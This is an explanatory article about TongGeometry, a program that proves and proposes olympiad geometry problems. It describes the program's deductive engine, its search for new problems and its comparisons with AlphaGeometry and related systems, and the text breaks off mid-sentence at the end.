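# TongGeometry: a system that proves and proposes olympiad geometry problems

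## Olympiad geometry and the programs built to prove it

TongGeometry is a computer program for plane geometry, the study of points, lines and circles on a flat surface. It proves theorems as hard as those set at mathematics olympiads and searches for new ones that could be used as olympiad problems. Its makers, at two institutions in Beijing, released a first account of it in December 2024 and published it in a journal in January 2026. Much of its design comes from older geometry provers, and its makers compare it mainly with one of these, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry of 2024.

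### What an olympiad problem asks for

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for students who have not yet entered university. It began in Romania in 1959, and more than 100 countries now take part, each with a team of up to six. Contestants work alone, without calculators, and have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. Each problem is worth 7 points. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, number theory and geometry and require no calculus. About half of the contestants win a medal, and about one in twelve wins gold.

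A typical geometry problem describes a figure in a few sentences and asks for a proof, such as that two segments are equal or that four points lie on one circle. A drawing gets no credit as a proof, however careful it is. Every country except the host may submit problems, a committee draws up a shortlist, and the team leaders choose the final six. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) note in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, the preprint that introduced TongGeometry, that mathematicians hold the setting of such problems in high regard. The best problems look simple but take exceptional ingenuity to solve, and they usually have some elegance, often a symmetry in the figure.

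Contestants may put the figure on coordinates and calculate, but synthetic proofs are more admired. A synthetic proof moves from one geometric fact to the next (equal angles, similar triangles, points on a common circle) without coordinates, so a reader can follow each step on the drawing.

A triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. To prove this for a triangle ABC with AB = AC, we need to show that the angle at B equals the angle at C. A common way to show that two angles are equal is to find them in two congruent triangles, which are triangles of the same size and shape. The figure has only one triangle, but joining A to the midpoint D of BC creates two more, ABD and ACD. AB equals AC by assumption, BD equals CD because D is the midpoint, and both triangles have the side AD. All three sides are equal, so the triangles are congruent and the angle ABD equals the angle ACD.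 Since D lies between B and C, these are the angles of the original triangle at B and C.

The point D is an auxiliary construction, a point, line or circle that the problem does not mention and the solver adds to make a proof possible. Once D is in the figure, the rest of the proof is routine. But nothing in the problem statement suggests D, and no rule of the form "if these facts hold, so does that one" will produce it.

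Whether a proof needs such an addition depends on the rules available. Pappus of Alexandria proved the same theorem without D by comparing triangle ABC with its mirror image ACB. A program that already had the theorem as a rule would finish in one step. Such shortcuts are rare in olympiad problems.

The rules of deduction fit on a few pages, but the number of possible constructions is unlimited. Given ten points placed at random, one could add the midpoint of any two (45 choices), the centre of the circle through any three (120), the foot of the perpendicular from one point to the line through two others (360), or the intersection of two lines that join separate pairs (630). These four kinds of construction alone allow 1,155 first moves and more than 1.5 billion sequences of three moves. Three is a realistic number because *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu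 and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced AlphaGeometry, gives a proof of Problem 3 of the 2015 IMO that adds three points. Most of the sequences don't lead to a proof, and a program that tries them blindly will run out of time long before it finds one that does. Researchers have worked on this difficulty since 1959, when Herbert Gelernter described an early geometry-proving program.

### Algebra against deduction

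One way round the difficulty is to give up on synthetic proof altogether. In 1977 the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsün found a method that turns a theorem of geometry into a question about polynomials. The isosceles triangle again shows the idea. Put B at (0, 0), C at (u, 0) and A at (x, y). The hypothesis AB = AC becomes x² + y² = (x − u)² + y², which simplifies to

h = u(2x − u) = 0.

The angles at B and C have the tangents y/x and y/(u − x), so the conclusion that they are equal becomes

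g = y(u − 2x) = 0.

A line of algebra gives u·g = −y·h. If h is zero, then u·g is zero. Since B and C are different points, u is not zero, so g must be zero. This proves the theorem without using a midpoint.

Wu's method does the same for figures with many points. The user lists the points in an order in which they could be drawn, which separates the coordinates that can be chosen freely from the dependent ones, which earlier choices fix. The program then rewrites the hypotheses in a triangular form, where the first equation contains one dependent coordinate and each later equation adds one more. It divides the conclusion by these equations in turn, starting with the last. A remainder of zero proves the conclusion for every figure except degenerate ones, such as a triangle whose corners B and C coincide.

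In principle, this method can settle any statement that an equality holds in a figure, which covers most of olympiad geometry. Zhang and colleagues object that the reduction is mechanical, with intermediate polynomials that mean almost nothing on the diagram, and that it can take a great deal of time and memory. Later results have somewhat weakened the objection about time and memory. Trinh and colleagues assembled a test set of thirty IMO problems, IMO-AG-30, and credited Wu's method with solving ten of them at a limit of 48 hours per problem. When another group reran the method for *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024), it solved fifteen, including some that no other method in the comparison solved. In runs that combined it with deductive methods, the group allowed only five minutes per problem on a laptop. The polynomials are still hard to interpret, since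 a contestant learns nothing about a figure from u·g = −y·h, and a real olympiad problem produces far longer ones.

Shang-Ching Chou, who had built a theorem prover on Wu's method in the 1980s, later looked for machine proofs that people could read. The most important result for TongGeometry is the deductive database (DD), which Chou, Gao and Zhang (2000) developed into a full system in *A Deductive Database Approach to Automated Geometry Theorem Proving and Discovering*. A DD starts with the facts that define a figure and a fixed list of geometric rules. One rule might be that if M is the midpoint of AB and N is the midpoint of AC, then MN is parallel to BC. The program looks for facts that match the conditions of a rule, adds the conclusion to its store, and repeats until it reaches the fixpoint, where a full pass adds nothing new. Computer scientists call this forward chaining because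 the program reasons from the given facts to whatever follows from them, without a particular goal.

Even a simple figure produces many facts, and many of them restate one another (AB parallel to CD, BA parallel to DC). Chou, Gao and Zhang could cut the database to about a hundredth of its size by giving it more structure. On 160 figures, their program found most of the well-known properties and often some unexpected ones, a few of them possibly new. The proofs were short and purely geometric.

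However, Baeta and Quaresma (2023) stress in *Towards a geometry deductive database prover* that the method is not a decision procedure, and that what it can prove depends on the rules its programmers chose. A statement missing from the fixpoint may be false, or it may be true but not provable with those rules.

A proof may also need a point that isn't in the figure. The rules only connect points that are already there, so the fixpoint of the isosceles triangle will never contain D. Chou, Gao and Zhang saw this and worked on ways to add auxiliary points, but they used patterns written beforehand, which cover only the constructions people had thought of. Trinh and colleagues count 18 of these patterns, alongside 75 deduction rules. One pattern, roughly, is to extend AO beyond O to a point C with OC = OA when OA and OB are equal and perpendicular. On the thirty IMO problems, the patterns raised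 the score of a deductive database from seven to nine.

### AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry replaced the hand-written patterns with a language model, a neural network that learns to continue a text. It is a neuro-symbolic system, in which the network makes suggestions and a rule-based engine checks them. Training the network required far more machine-verifiable geometry proofs than people had written, so Trinh and colleagues used the engine to generate training material from random figures.

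Their program draws each figure one object at a time, adding each object by a random construction (a midpoint, an incentre, a point on a given line), so the conditions can never contradict one another. It drew nearly a billion figures this way, without using any human-written problems. The symbolic engine then derives everything it can from each figure.

The engine has two parts that take turns. One is a deductive database in the manner of Chou, Gao and Zhang. The other, which Trinh and colleagues call algebraic reasoning (AR), handles the sums of angles, lengths and ratios that olympiad solvers call "chasing" and that a list of rules covers badly. AR writes every known equality as a linear equation. The equality of the angles ABC and XYZ, for instance, becomes

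s(AB) − s(BC) = s(XY) − s(YZ),

where s(AB) stands for the direction of the line AB, measured from a fixed axis. Ratios of lengths take the same form once one replaces the lengths by their logarithms. Gaussian elimination, the standard procedure for solving linear equations, then brings out equalities that nobody had stated: from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d it follows that b = d. Whatever AR finds goes back to the deductive database as new facts, and the exchange continues until neither part has anything to add.

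From any derived fact, the program can trace the proof backwards and collect the smallest set of conditions that the proof used. This gives a theorem with its proof. For Problem 1 of the 2004 IMO, tracing showed that AlphaGeometry's proof never used the condition that a certain point was the midpoint of a side, so it proved a more general theorem than the translated problem asked for.

The same tracing also identifies auxiliary constructions. Suppose a random figure contains a triangle ABC, the feet D and E of two of its altitudes, and the point H where those altitudes meet. The engine derives that HA is perpendicular to BC, which means the third altitude also passes through H. The theorem can be stated without D and E, since H is fixed by requiring BH to be perpendicular to AC and CH to be perpendicular to AB, but the proof uses both points. The program therefore moves D and E from the statement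 to the proof, as constructions that a solver would have to invent. It also reruns the engine with subsets of the added points removed, and discards any the proof doesn't need.

Removing duplicates left 100 million theorems with proofs, 9 million of which contained at least one auxiliary construction. A language model with 151 million parameters, small by the standards of 2024, was trained first on all of them and then on those 9 million.

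AlphaGeometry starts each problem by running the engine alone. If the engine reaches the fixpoint without proving the goal, the language model proposes one construction, such as a point X that makes ABCX a parallelogram. The engine runs again on the larger figure, and if it still can't prove the goal, the model proposes another point. In Trinh and colleagues' example of the isosceles triangle, the engine stops, the model adds the midpoint of BC, and the engine completes the proof. On hard problems the program explores up to 512 sequences of constructions in parallel, for at most 16 rounds, and ranks them by the probability the language model assigns to each.

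A geometry proof written entirely by a language model may contain a false step. AlphaGeometry avoids this because every deduction comes from the engine, so a bad suggestion from the network only wastes computing time. It solved 25 of the thirty problems this way.

Trinh and colleagues used a small language made for figures because Lean, a general language for computer-checked proofs, would have needed much groundwork before it could express most IMO geometry. Their language can state about 75% of the IMO geometry problems set since 2000, not counting combinatorial geometry, and it cannot state geometric inequalities. TongGeometry has its own special language and largely shares these limits. *MechGeo* (2026) describes a later system that works in Lean, so Lean's own small checking program verifies each proof.

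### GeoGen and TongGeometry

AlphaGeometry was trained on random theorems that were not meant for people. Most lack the symmetry that problem committees look for, which Trinh and colleagues considered an advantage because it gave the model a wider range of figures to learn from. Patrik Bak had already worked on finding theorems suitable for competitions in 2020 with GeoGen, a program he wrote for his master's thesis.

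GeoGen starts from a simple figure such as a triangle, keeps adding points, lines and circles, and looks for properties that hold in the result. It tests each property numerically, in coordinates, on five random figures. An equality that is false in general holds only for rare, special positions of the points, so a random figure will almost never satisfy it by chance. However, the test does not show why a property holds. GeoGen has a simple prover, but uses it only to discard theorems that it can prove quickly, because these are too easy for a competition. It scores the remaining theorems on their promise as problems, and people have to find the proofs.

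Zhang and colleagues call GeoGen a theorem guesser for this reason. The term fairly describes its logic, though GeoGen has a strong competition record. It helped produce Problem 4 of the 2022 IMO, and one of its finds reached the 2020 IMO shortlist with its statement unchanged. Computers were thus already helping to set problems at the highest level before TongGeometry. But GeoGen could not supply proofs for the hard problems it produced, and to do that a program has to handle auxiliary constructions.

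TongGeometry combines the two lines of work. Its eight authors, with Chi Zhang listed first and Song-Chun Zhu last, come from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. "Tong" is Chinese for "general". The project took two years, and Bak advised the group on how to score problems automatically.

TongGeometry's preprint came out in December 2024. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) recounts how two systems that work entirely in ordinary language, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO with full marks on five of the six problems. TongGeometry's journal version, *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2026), appeared in January 2026 as a cover article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

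## How the reasoning engine derives facts from a figure

TongGeometry uses the same reasoning engine to find new problems and to solve given ones. The engine is a deductive database of the kind developed by Chou, Gao and Zhang, so it derives every fact that its rules allow but never adds a point to the figure.

### Drawing the figure

The engine receives a figure as a sequence of drawing actions, each of which adds to the figure. Two of these actions appear in the proofs that Zhang and colleagues give for Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO. ExtendEqual(A, I) extends segment AI beyond I by its own length to create a point Z with AI = IZ. IntersectLineLine(X, e, Y, f) creates the point where lines Xe and Yf meet. In this problem, both actions create the same point, but each starts a different proof.

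*Seed-Prover* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed AI4Math team, describes Seed-Geometry, a successor to TongGeometry. Seed-Geometry builds figures using ruler-and-compass constructions, but combines some long sequences of steps into single actions. This shortens the description of a figure, which reduces the load on both the language model and the engine.

Olympiad problems often describe a figure in an order that cannot be followed to draw it. The 2024 problem has a triangle ABC with its incircle, the circle inside the triangle that touches all three sides. It defines X as the point on BC, other than C, for which the line through X parallel to AC touches the incircle. To draw X, this condition has to be translated into drawing steps. If the incircle touches AC at E, and e is the opposite end of the diameter through E, then the line through e parallel to AC meets BC at X. Zhang and colleagues count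 this translation among the unsolved difficulties, because problem setters often deliberately hide a simple construction behind a condition. Because of the translation, the engine may also start with points, such as e, that the problem never mentions.

### The facts the engine can state

The engine stores each fact in a fixed form. Nine forms appear in the two printed proofs:

| Example | Meaning |
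|---|---|
| eqline (Yf, Zf) | Yf and Zf are the same line, so Y, Z and f are collinear |
| eqcircle (None, CPY, None, PYZ) | The circle through C, P and Y is also the circle through P, Y and Z |
| cong (EF, ef) | The segments EF and ef have the same length |
| midp (I, AZ) | I is the midpoint of AZ |
| perp (AEI) | AE and EI are perpendicular |
| eqangle (KIL, XPY) | The angles KIL and XPY are equal |
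| eqratio (AC, AK, AZ, AI) | AC : AK = AZ : AI |
| simtri (ACZ, AKI) | The triangles are similar, with corners matched in the order given |
| contri (AFI, ZfI) | The triangles are congruent, with corners matched in the order given |

"None" apparently stands for the centre of a circle when no named point lies there.

AlphaGeometry's language also has nine basic kinds of fact. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), which describes AlphaGeometry's successor, lists them. Most match TongGeometry's, but AlphaGeometry has one kind for parallel lines and two for fixed values, such as "the angle between AB and CD is 30°", and none for similar or congruent triangles.

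### Full angles

The angles in these facts are full angles. The full angle from a line l to a line m is the anticlockwise turn that makes l parallel to m, measured modulo 180° because a 180° turn leaves a line's direction unchanged. The angle XYZ is the full angle from the line XY to the line YZ, and reversing the letters changes its sign.

Full angles help, for example, when four points A, B, P and Q lie on one circle. If P and Q are on the same side of AB, the ordinary angles APB and AQB are equal. If they are on opposite sides, the angles add up to 180°. A program that uses ordinary angles needs a rule for each case and has to determine which one applies. The full angles APB and AQB are equal in both cases, so one rule is enough.

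The 2024 problem is to prove that the angles KIL and YPX add up to 180°. In full angles, 180° equals zero, so KIL must equal the negative of YPX, which is XPY. The goal becomes eqangle (KIL, XPY).

Full angles can also prove that points are collinear. In one step of the first proof, the engine derives that angle YfZ equals angle IFf. Since I, F and f lie on one line, angle IFf is zero. Angle YfZ is therefore zero too, so Y, f and Z are collinear, whatever their order.

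The original deductive database already had rules for full angles (*A Rule Based Theorem Prover*, 2023). In *Combining Dynamic Geometry, Automated Geometry Theorem Proving and Diagrammatic Proofs*, Wilson and Fleuriot used a full-angle prover because its proofs do not depend on how the diagram is drawn.

However, full angles lose some information. An anticlockwise turn of 60° and a clockwise turn of 120° are the same full angle, but two sides of given lengths form different triangles at 60° and at 120°. A rule that infers similarity from one equal angle and the ratio of the sides next to it could therefore give a false result unless the program also checks whether each triangle's corners run clockwise or anticlockwise. AlphaGeometry2 gets this direction from the diagram and includes the check in its proofs. TongGeometry's proofs use the same kind of similarity rule, but Zhang and colleagues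 don't explain how the engine avoids this error.

### A small derivation

In an acute triangle ABC, the altitude from B meets AC at E, and the altitude from C meets AB at F. Triangle AEF is then similar to ABC, and the proof relies mainly on two rules about circles. If A, B, P and Q lie on one circle, then the angles APB and AQB are equal. Conversely, if those angles are equal and the points are not collinear, all four lie on one circle. *Synthesizing Multimodal Geometry Datasets from Scratch and Enabling Visual Alignment* (2026) lists both among the rules of an AlphaGeometry-type engine, and TongGeometry's printed proofs use both.

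The derivation could be written as follows in TongGeometry's notation. The number after each fact is the step that produced it, and zero means the fact comes with the figure.

```
[1] eqangle (BEC, BFC) because perp (BEC)[0], perp (BFC)[0]
[2] eqcircle (None, BCE, None, BCF) because eqangle (BEC, BFC)[1]
[3] eqangle (FBC, FEC) because eqcircle (None, BCE, None, BCF)[2]
[4] eqangle (ABC, FEA) because eqangle (FBC, FEC)[3],
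    eqline (AB, BF)[0], eqline (AE, CE)[0]
[5] eqangle (BAC, FAE) because eqline (AB, AF)[0], eqline (AC, AE)[0]
[6] simtri (ABC, AEF) because eqangle (ABC, FEA)[4],
    eqangle (BAC, FAE)[5]
```

The angles BEC and BFC are both right angles, so B, C, E and F lie on one circle. The directed angles FBC and FEC are therefore equal, since both stand on the chord FC. Because F lies on AB and E lies on AC, step 4 rewrites FBC as ABC and FEC as FEA. Triangles ABC and AEF also share the angle at A, so they have two equal angles and are similar. The letters in FEA and FAE are in reverse order because AEF is a mirror-image copy of ABC, so its angles turn the other way.

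The engine continues past step 6 until it reaches the fixpoint, because it is not given step 6 as a goal. *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry* (2024) writes this as a growing chain of sets, D₀ ⊂ D₁ ⊂ … ⊂ Dₖ, where D₀ holds the facts of the construction and Dₖ is the fixpoint. Here the first pass would add steps 1 and 5, the second pass step 2, and the fifth pass the similarity. A sixth would derive from the similarity that AB : AE = AC : AF. The process must stop because no rule creates a new point, and a finite set of points has only finitely many facts of these kinds.

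### Parent facts and readable proofs

The facts after "because" are the parents of the new fact. If the engine stores them, it can trace any fact backwards, as AlphaGeometry does. For the similarity, it starts at step 6, collects the parents in steps 4 and 5, then their parents, and so on back to the facts with a zero. This leaves out everything else the engine has derived about the figure. The collected steps, printed in order, are a proof. A reader can check each step on the drawing because it applies one geometric rule to a few named facts. In *Building Dynamic Mathematical Models with Geometry Expert*, Gao describes an earlier program that could produce such a proof for every property in its database.

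TongGeometry's two proofs for the 2024 problem have 33 and 46 steps. A gold medallist from that year's IMO judged both correct. However, both are less complete than their step counts suggest, because they cite facts marked zero that the problem does not state. Step 15 of the first proof, for example, uses the fact that the angles FEe and YCP are equal without proving it. They are equal because both are half the angle at A, but a contestant would need several lines to show this.

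Recording parents becomes harder when one fact has several derivations. If a program has derived a = b, b = c, c = d and also a = d directly, a proof that a equals d should not go through b and c, because the detour may bring in an auxiliary point that the proof doesn't need. Trinh and colleagues therefore have AlphaGeometry store the equalities it derives in a network and search it for the shortest connection between two quantities. For points on a common line or circle, finding the smallest set of parents exactly is too slow, so the program uses a good approximation. Zhang and colleagues do not say how TongGeometry chooses between derivations.

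### Rules or linear algebra

Zhang and colleagues consider AlphaGeometry's engine "redundant and suboptimal". They left out its algebraic reasoning (AR) and redesigned the deductive database (DD). Without a neural network, their engine solves 18 of the 30 IMO problems in IMO-AG-30, compared with 14 for AlphaGeometry's DD and AR together.

TongGeometry still adds and subtracts angles, but it does so by rule. The first proof ends by deriving eqangle (KIL, XPY) from eqangle (AIK, PYX) and eqangle (AIL, PXY). Written out, the calculation is

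KIL = AIL − AIK = PXY − PYX = PXY + XYP = XPY.

The last equality holds because the three full angles of a triangle, PXY, XYP and YPX, add up to zero. The engine does all of this in one step.

A rule of this kind covers one pattern of addition. The engine can derive a longer sum only if it can store every intermediate result as a fact, and an equation between the directions of six different lines fits none of the nine forms. AR can store such an equation as a row in a table of coefficients. The table also has columns for constants, so AR can calculate with an angle of known size or a ratio such as 5 : 12, which matters for problems that ask for a value. *Seed-Prover* reports that the IMO problems AlphaGeometry2 solved and Seed-Geometry did not were calculations rather than proofs, and suggests that AlphaGeometry2's algebra may explain the difference.

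The extra power of solving linear equations makes a fact's parents harder to find. When a rule produces a fact, the parents are the facts that matched the rule's conditions. Solving linear equations combines many of them, so AlphaGeometry has to work out afterwards which ones a result needed. Trinh and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem of finding the smallest combination of the original equations, added and subtracted a whole number of times, that gives the new one.

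In Trinh and colleagues' own tests, adding AR to a classical deductive database doubled its score. TongGeometry's score of 18 against 14 shows that a better database can more than make up for the lack of AR, but not that a geometry engine is better off without it. Zhang and colleagues did not test their database with AR added, which might have solved more problems. They also translated the problems into a different language for each system, and a translation may supply useful points, such as e in the 2024 problem.

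An engine with algebra has since come close to the same score. *Aristotle* (2025), by the Harmonic Team, describes Yuclid, a DD and AR engine that solves 17 of the thirty. An optional extension with the law of sines solves one more but makes the program about ten times slower. Part of Yuclid's strength comes from new rules. The team generated theorems, looked for small ones (up to four points) that needed an auxiliary construction, and turned several of these into rules, so the engine no longer needs the construction. TongGeometry may also owe its score to a richer list of rules.

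Readers cannot check this from the preprint, because it lists neither the engine's rules nor its drawing actions. It also does not explain what the redesign changed or how long the engine takes by itself. *GenesisGeo* (2025), which describes another engine in AlphaGeometry's line, prints that engine's full rule set and explains that its developers removed rules that followed from others or that AR already covered. A comparable list for TongGeometry would show which rules take the place of AR.

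Chervonyi and colleagues disagree with Zhang and colleagues, arguing that algebraic reasoning is the core of solving geometry problems. They point out that many contestants solve even very hard ones with complex numbers or trigonometry. TongGeometry's score is evidence that a program can solve many olympiad geometry problems without a separate algebra component, although its rules for adding angles do some of what such a component would do.

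### Faster engines

Solvers and problem generators run their engines repeatedly, so the engine's speed limits how much they can search. AlphaGeometry's first engine tried each rule on all combinations of points. In the worst case, the time it needed to search for similar triangles grew with the eighth power of the number of points, which is 25.6 billion for twenty points.

AlphaGeometry2 looks for similar triangles and for points on a common circle without comparing every candidate with every other. It goes through all triples of points once and labels each triangle by its shape. Triangles with the same label are similar. For circles, it labels every point X and segment AB with A, B and the angle AXB. In the triangle with two altitudes, the points E and F would both get the label "B, C, 90°", which puts them on one circle with B and C. AR computes the labels by reducing each angle or length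 to a standard form, so that equal quantities look the same. The number of AR queries now grows at most with the cube of the number of points, which is 8,000 for twenty points.

This design relies on algebra even more than the first AlphaGeometry did. Chervonyi and colleagues dropped the explicit rules about parallel and perpendicular lines because AR already makes those deductions. They also rewrote the central calculation in C++ for speed. On 25 IMO problems that the engine could not solve alone, the average run time fell from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4.

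The new engine can also handle two names for one point. Suppose the lines a and b meet at X, and the goal is to prove that X lies on a circle. It may be easier to define X′ as a point where a meets the circle, then prove that X′ lies on b. Since a and b meet only at X, X′ must be X, so X lies on the circle. The first AlphaGeometry could not handle two points in the same place. The language model still has to supply X′. Without the language model, the engine's score on the thirty problems rose only from 14 to 15. Chervonyi and colleagues had deliberately kept its rules about as strong as before.

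To save time, Yuclid first uses a drawing with coordinates to find the applications of its rules whose conditions and conclusions are numerically true there. It then tries to prove only these. With the drawings prepared in advance, it solves its 17 problems and reaches the fixpoint on the other 13 in about 0.4 seconds on a single processor core.

TongGeometry's engine was written in Python, which is convenient but slow. ByteDance's team rewrote the engine in C++ for Seed-Geometry and made it roughly 100 times faster. Its search for new problems became about eight times as efficient.

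## How it searches for new problems

TongGeometry finds new problems by drawing a figure, running the engine to derive everything it can, and then picking out the facts that would make a problem. A contestant works in the opposite order, starting with a statement and looking for a proof.

Zhang and colleagues describe the possible figures as a tree with an empty canvas at the root. Each branch is one drawing action, such as placing a triangle or taking a midpoint, and leads to a larger figure. A path is a sequence of actions starting from the root, and a state is the figure at any point along it. The tree is finite, presumably because the list of actions is finite and the program limits the length of a path.

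### From a figure to a problem

One of the known theorems that the search rediscovered shows how a figure becomes a problem. Suppose a path has drawn these objects:

- an acute triangle ABC
- D, E and F, the feet of the altitudes from A, B and C
- H, the point where the altitudes BE and CF meet
- P, the centre of the circle through B, C and H
- N, the centre of the circle through D, E and F
- O, the centre of the circle through A, B and C

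In this figure, N is the midpoint of AP. One proof uses the point O. The segments AH and OP are parallel and equal in length, so AHPO is a parallelogram, and its diagonals AP and HO have the same midpoint. A classical theorem about the circle through D, E and F shows that N is the midpoint of HO, and therefore of AP.

Backward tracing follows this fact through its parents to the drawing actions behind it. The fact involves A, P and N. Drawing P requires B, C and H, and drawing H requires E and F. Drawing N requires D, E and F. The statement therefore has to mention every object in the list except O. The proof also uses O, so O becomes an auxiliary construction.

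In general, let S(g) be the constructions needed to draw the objects that a fact g names, and let U(g) be the constructions that its proof uses. Both sets include everything that their members depend on. Then

context = S(g),

auxiliaries = the members of U(g) that are not in S(g),

and g itself is the goal. Trinh and colleagues, whose AlphaGeometry separates its training problems in the same way, call the set of auxiliaries the dependency difference.

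TongGeometry keeps a fact only if it has at least one auxiliary. Without one, the engine could prove the fact directly from the statement, so the problem would usually be too easy for an olympiad and couldn't teach a model which constructions to add. In *我国在通用人工智能逻辑推理领域实现重大跨越* (杨, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, TongGeometry's first author, Chi Zhang, says more broadly that a statement is attractive as an olympiad problem when it is much harder to prove than to construct.

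Working in this order makes auxiliary constructions easy to find. A contestant who reads the statement about N has to think of adding O, but the generator has already drawn it, perhaps among many useless points, and the trace shows that the proof used it.

However, even if one proof uses O, another may not need it. AlphaGeometry's check, which reruns the engine without each subset of the added points, can take up to 1,024 runs for ten points. Chervonyi and colleagues found this too slow for the larger figures of AlphaGeometry2. Their program removes one point at a time and leaves it out if the engine can still prove the goal, so ten points take ten runs. It starts with points that no other point depends on and works back to the earliest ones. None of the points left at the end can be removed, although a different, smaller set might also have worked.

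Zhang and colleagues state that all their problems require auxiliary constructions, but the preprint doesn't describe a test of this. An engine with one more rule, or with AlphaGeometry's algebraic reasoning, might also prove some of these theorems without such constructions.

### What guides the search

A program that chose its moves at random would draw many figures that don't resemble olympiad problems. If it picked evenly among the 1,155 moves counted earlier for ten points, 55% of its choices would be intersections of lines, because more of those are possible. Only 4% would be midpoints, which problem setters use far more often.

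Zhang and colleagues therefore guided the search with statistics from 196 past olympiad problems. They don't specify in the preprint what they counted. It may have been how often each action occurs, perhaps given the actions before it. If so, the program could choose "midpoint" about as often as problem setters do, then pick the two points. ByteDance took a similar approach for Seed-Geometry, using problems from more than twenty years of competitions, but *Seed-Prover* doesn't define the statistics either.

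In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), Duan, Liang and colleagues say that TongGeometry's generator is similar to GeoGen, the earlier program that proposes competition problems, but that further technical details of TongGeometry's generator are not available.

The search also favours symmetric figures, meaning those whose description stays the same when some of their points exchange names. In the example above, swapping B with C and E with F leaves the definitions of D, H, P, N and O unchanged, even if the triangle isn't isosceles. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding two points also gives the figure a rotational symmetry. Let Q be the centre of the circle through A, C and H, and R the centre of the circle through A, B and H. Then N is the midpoint of AP, BQ and CR, so the theorem holds in the same way for all three corners.

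In Peking University's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry* (2026), a reprint of a *South China Morning Post* article, the caption to a diagram of the method describes a search through the tree "while preserving symmetry". TongGeometry could do this by adding constructions in matching pairs, such as the foot of the altitude from B and then the foot of the altitude from C, but the preprint doesn't say whether it does. However, 61% of TongGeometry's problems are symmetric, whereas Trinh and colleagues found that most of AlphaGeometry's random theorems were not.

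A third aid is the replay buffer, a store of promising states from which the search can restart. This helps because a long path rarely leads to any particular figure. If a figure takes eight specific actions and the program has a one-in-ten chance of choosing each, about one path in 100 million will produce it. Once the figure is in the buffer, the program can build on it in many ways without having to find it again.

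Zhang and colleagues found that the buffer contained figures that olympiad contestants study as starting points for problems. One contains the mixtilinear incircle, which touches two sides of a triangle and the inside of its circumcircle. The line through the points where it touches the two sides passes through the incentre, the centre of the triangle's ordinary incircle. The figure also contains the midpoints of two arcs of the circumcircle, each equally far from the incentre and two corners of the triangle. A coach of the US team has called this figure the "richest configuration".

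The buffer helps the search reach complicated figures, but it probably makes the results less varied, since problems from the same starting state share much of their figure. The preprint doesn't explain how the program identifies promising states.

### Many paths to one figure

Two paths may draw the same objects in different orders. According to 杨's article, TongGeometry uses a "normalised representation" (规范化表示) that shrinks the search space by several orders of magnitude and so prevents an explosion in the number of paths. The article doesn't explain the technique, and the preprint doesn't mention it by name.

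If k constructions don't depend on one another, a program can draw them in k! orders, all of which produce the same figure. Five constructions give 5! = 120 orders, and eight give 40,320. Most real figures allow fewer orders because some objects have to come before others. The example with N contains seven constructions after the triangle: D, E, F, H, P, N and O. H must follow E and F, P must follow H, and N must follow D, E and F, which reduces the number of possible orders from 5,040 to 168. Renaming the corners of the triangle adds more descriptions of the same figure.

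A normalised representation would give all these descriptions one standard form. For example, the program could list independent constructions in a fixed order and name points as they appear. AlphaGeometry does something similar with its finished proofs, sorting the terms before it looks for duplicates. That saves storage and training time, but by then the engine has already processed every copy. To shrink the search itself, a program has to recognise a repeated state before it runs the engine, or avoid drawing it at all. A program can draw five independent constructions in 120 different orders, and a rule that they must follow a fixed order would leave only one.

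A reduction by several orders of magnitude is therefore plausible for figures with many independent parts. But neither 杨's article nor the preprint gives a measurement, such as a count of the states explored with and without the technique.

### What the 6.7 billion problems are

The main search ran on 10,368 processor cores for 30 days, or about 7.5 million core-hours. Zhang and colleagues report these totals:

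| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Paths followed | 170,883,417 |
| Unique paths | 143,379,886 |
| Unique states | 1,851,166,755 |
| Configurations that require auxiliaries | 109,157,477 |
| Unique configurations | 70,703,508 |
| Problems after filtering | 6,688,310,403 |
| Symmetric problems | 4,096,680,574 |

A configuration is a pair of context and auxiliaries. A problem adds a goal, so one configuration can produce many problems.

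About 16% of the paths repeated an earlier one. The preprint doesn't specify whether the same constructions in a different order count as a separate path. There were about 13 unique states for every unique path, so the typical figure was fairly large. On average, a unique path produced 0.76 configurations, and about 35% of all configurations were duplicates. Two different figures can produce the same configuration if they differ only in a point that no proof uses, because tracing removes that point.

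The largest increase comes in the step from configurations to problems. The 70.7 million configurations yield 6.7 billion problems, an average of about 95 goals per configuration, or more if the filter removed whole configurations. So the 6.7 billion figure counts combinations of a context, a set of auxiliaries and a goal rather than separate geometric ideas.

Many of these goals may be closely related. In the engine's notation, "N is the midpoint of AP" is one fact, and "AN and NP have the same length" and "A, N and P lie on one line" are two more. In one of its proofs for the 2024 IMO problem, TongGeometry derives all three kinds of fact about another midpoint. Similar triangles can produce even more goals, since one pair can give three pairs of equal angles and several equal ratios. In a symmetric figure, a fact about B and E may also have a matching fact about C and F. A problem committee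 would regard most of these as versions of one problem.

Zhang and colleagues don't say which of these versions their filter removed. If it left most of them in, the 70.7 million unique configurations are a better measure of how much geometry the search covered. Even that number may include near-duplicates, such as two contexts that differ by a single point.

*Seed-Prover* appears to count problems differently. It reports 230 million unique problems from a search of just over seven days. The team trained its model on pairs of context and auxiliaries without a goal, so "problem" probably means such a pair here. The reported speed fits this reading, since Seed-Geometry's search was about eight times as efficient as TongGeometry's. Its daily output was roughly 14 times TongGeometry's if TongGeometry's unique configurations are counted, but only about a seventh of it if TongGeometry's 6.7 billion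 problems are counted. The comparison is rough because *Seed-Prover* doesn't give the number of cores. If the reading is right, Seed-Geometry's collection is more than three times as large as TongGeometry's collection of unique configurations.

### Comparison with AlphaGeometry's data

Zhang and colleagues say that they used the same computational budget as AlphaGeometry, and the published figures support this:

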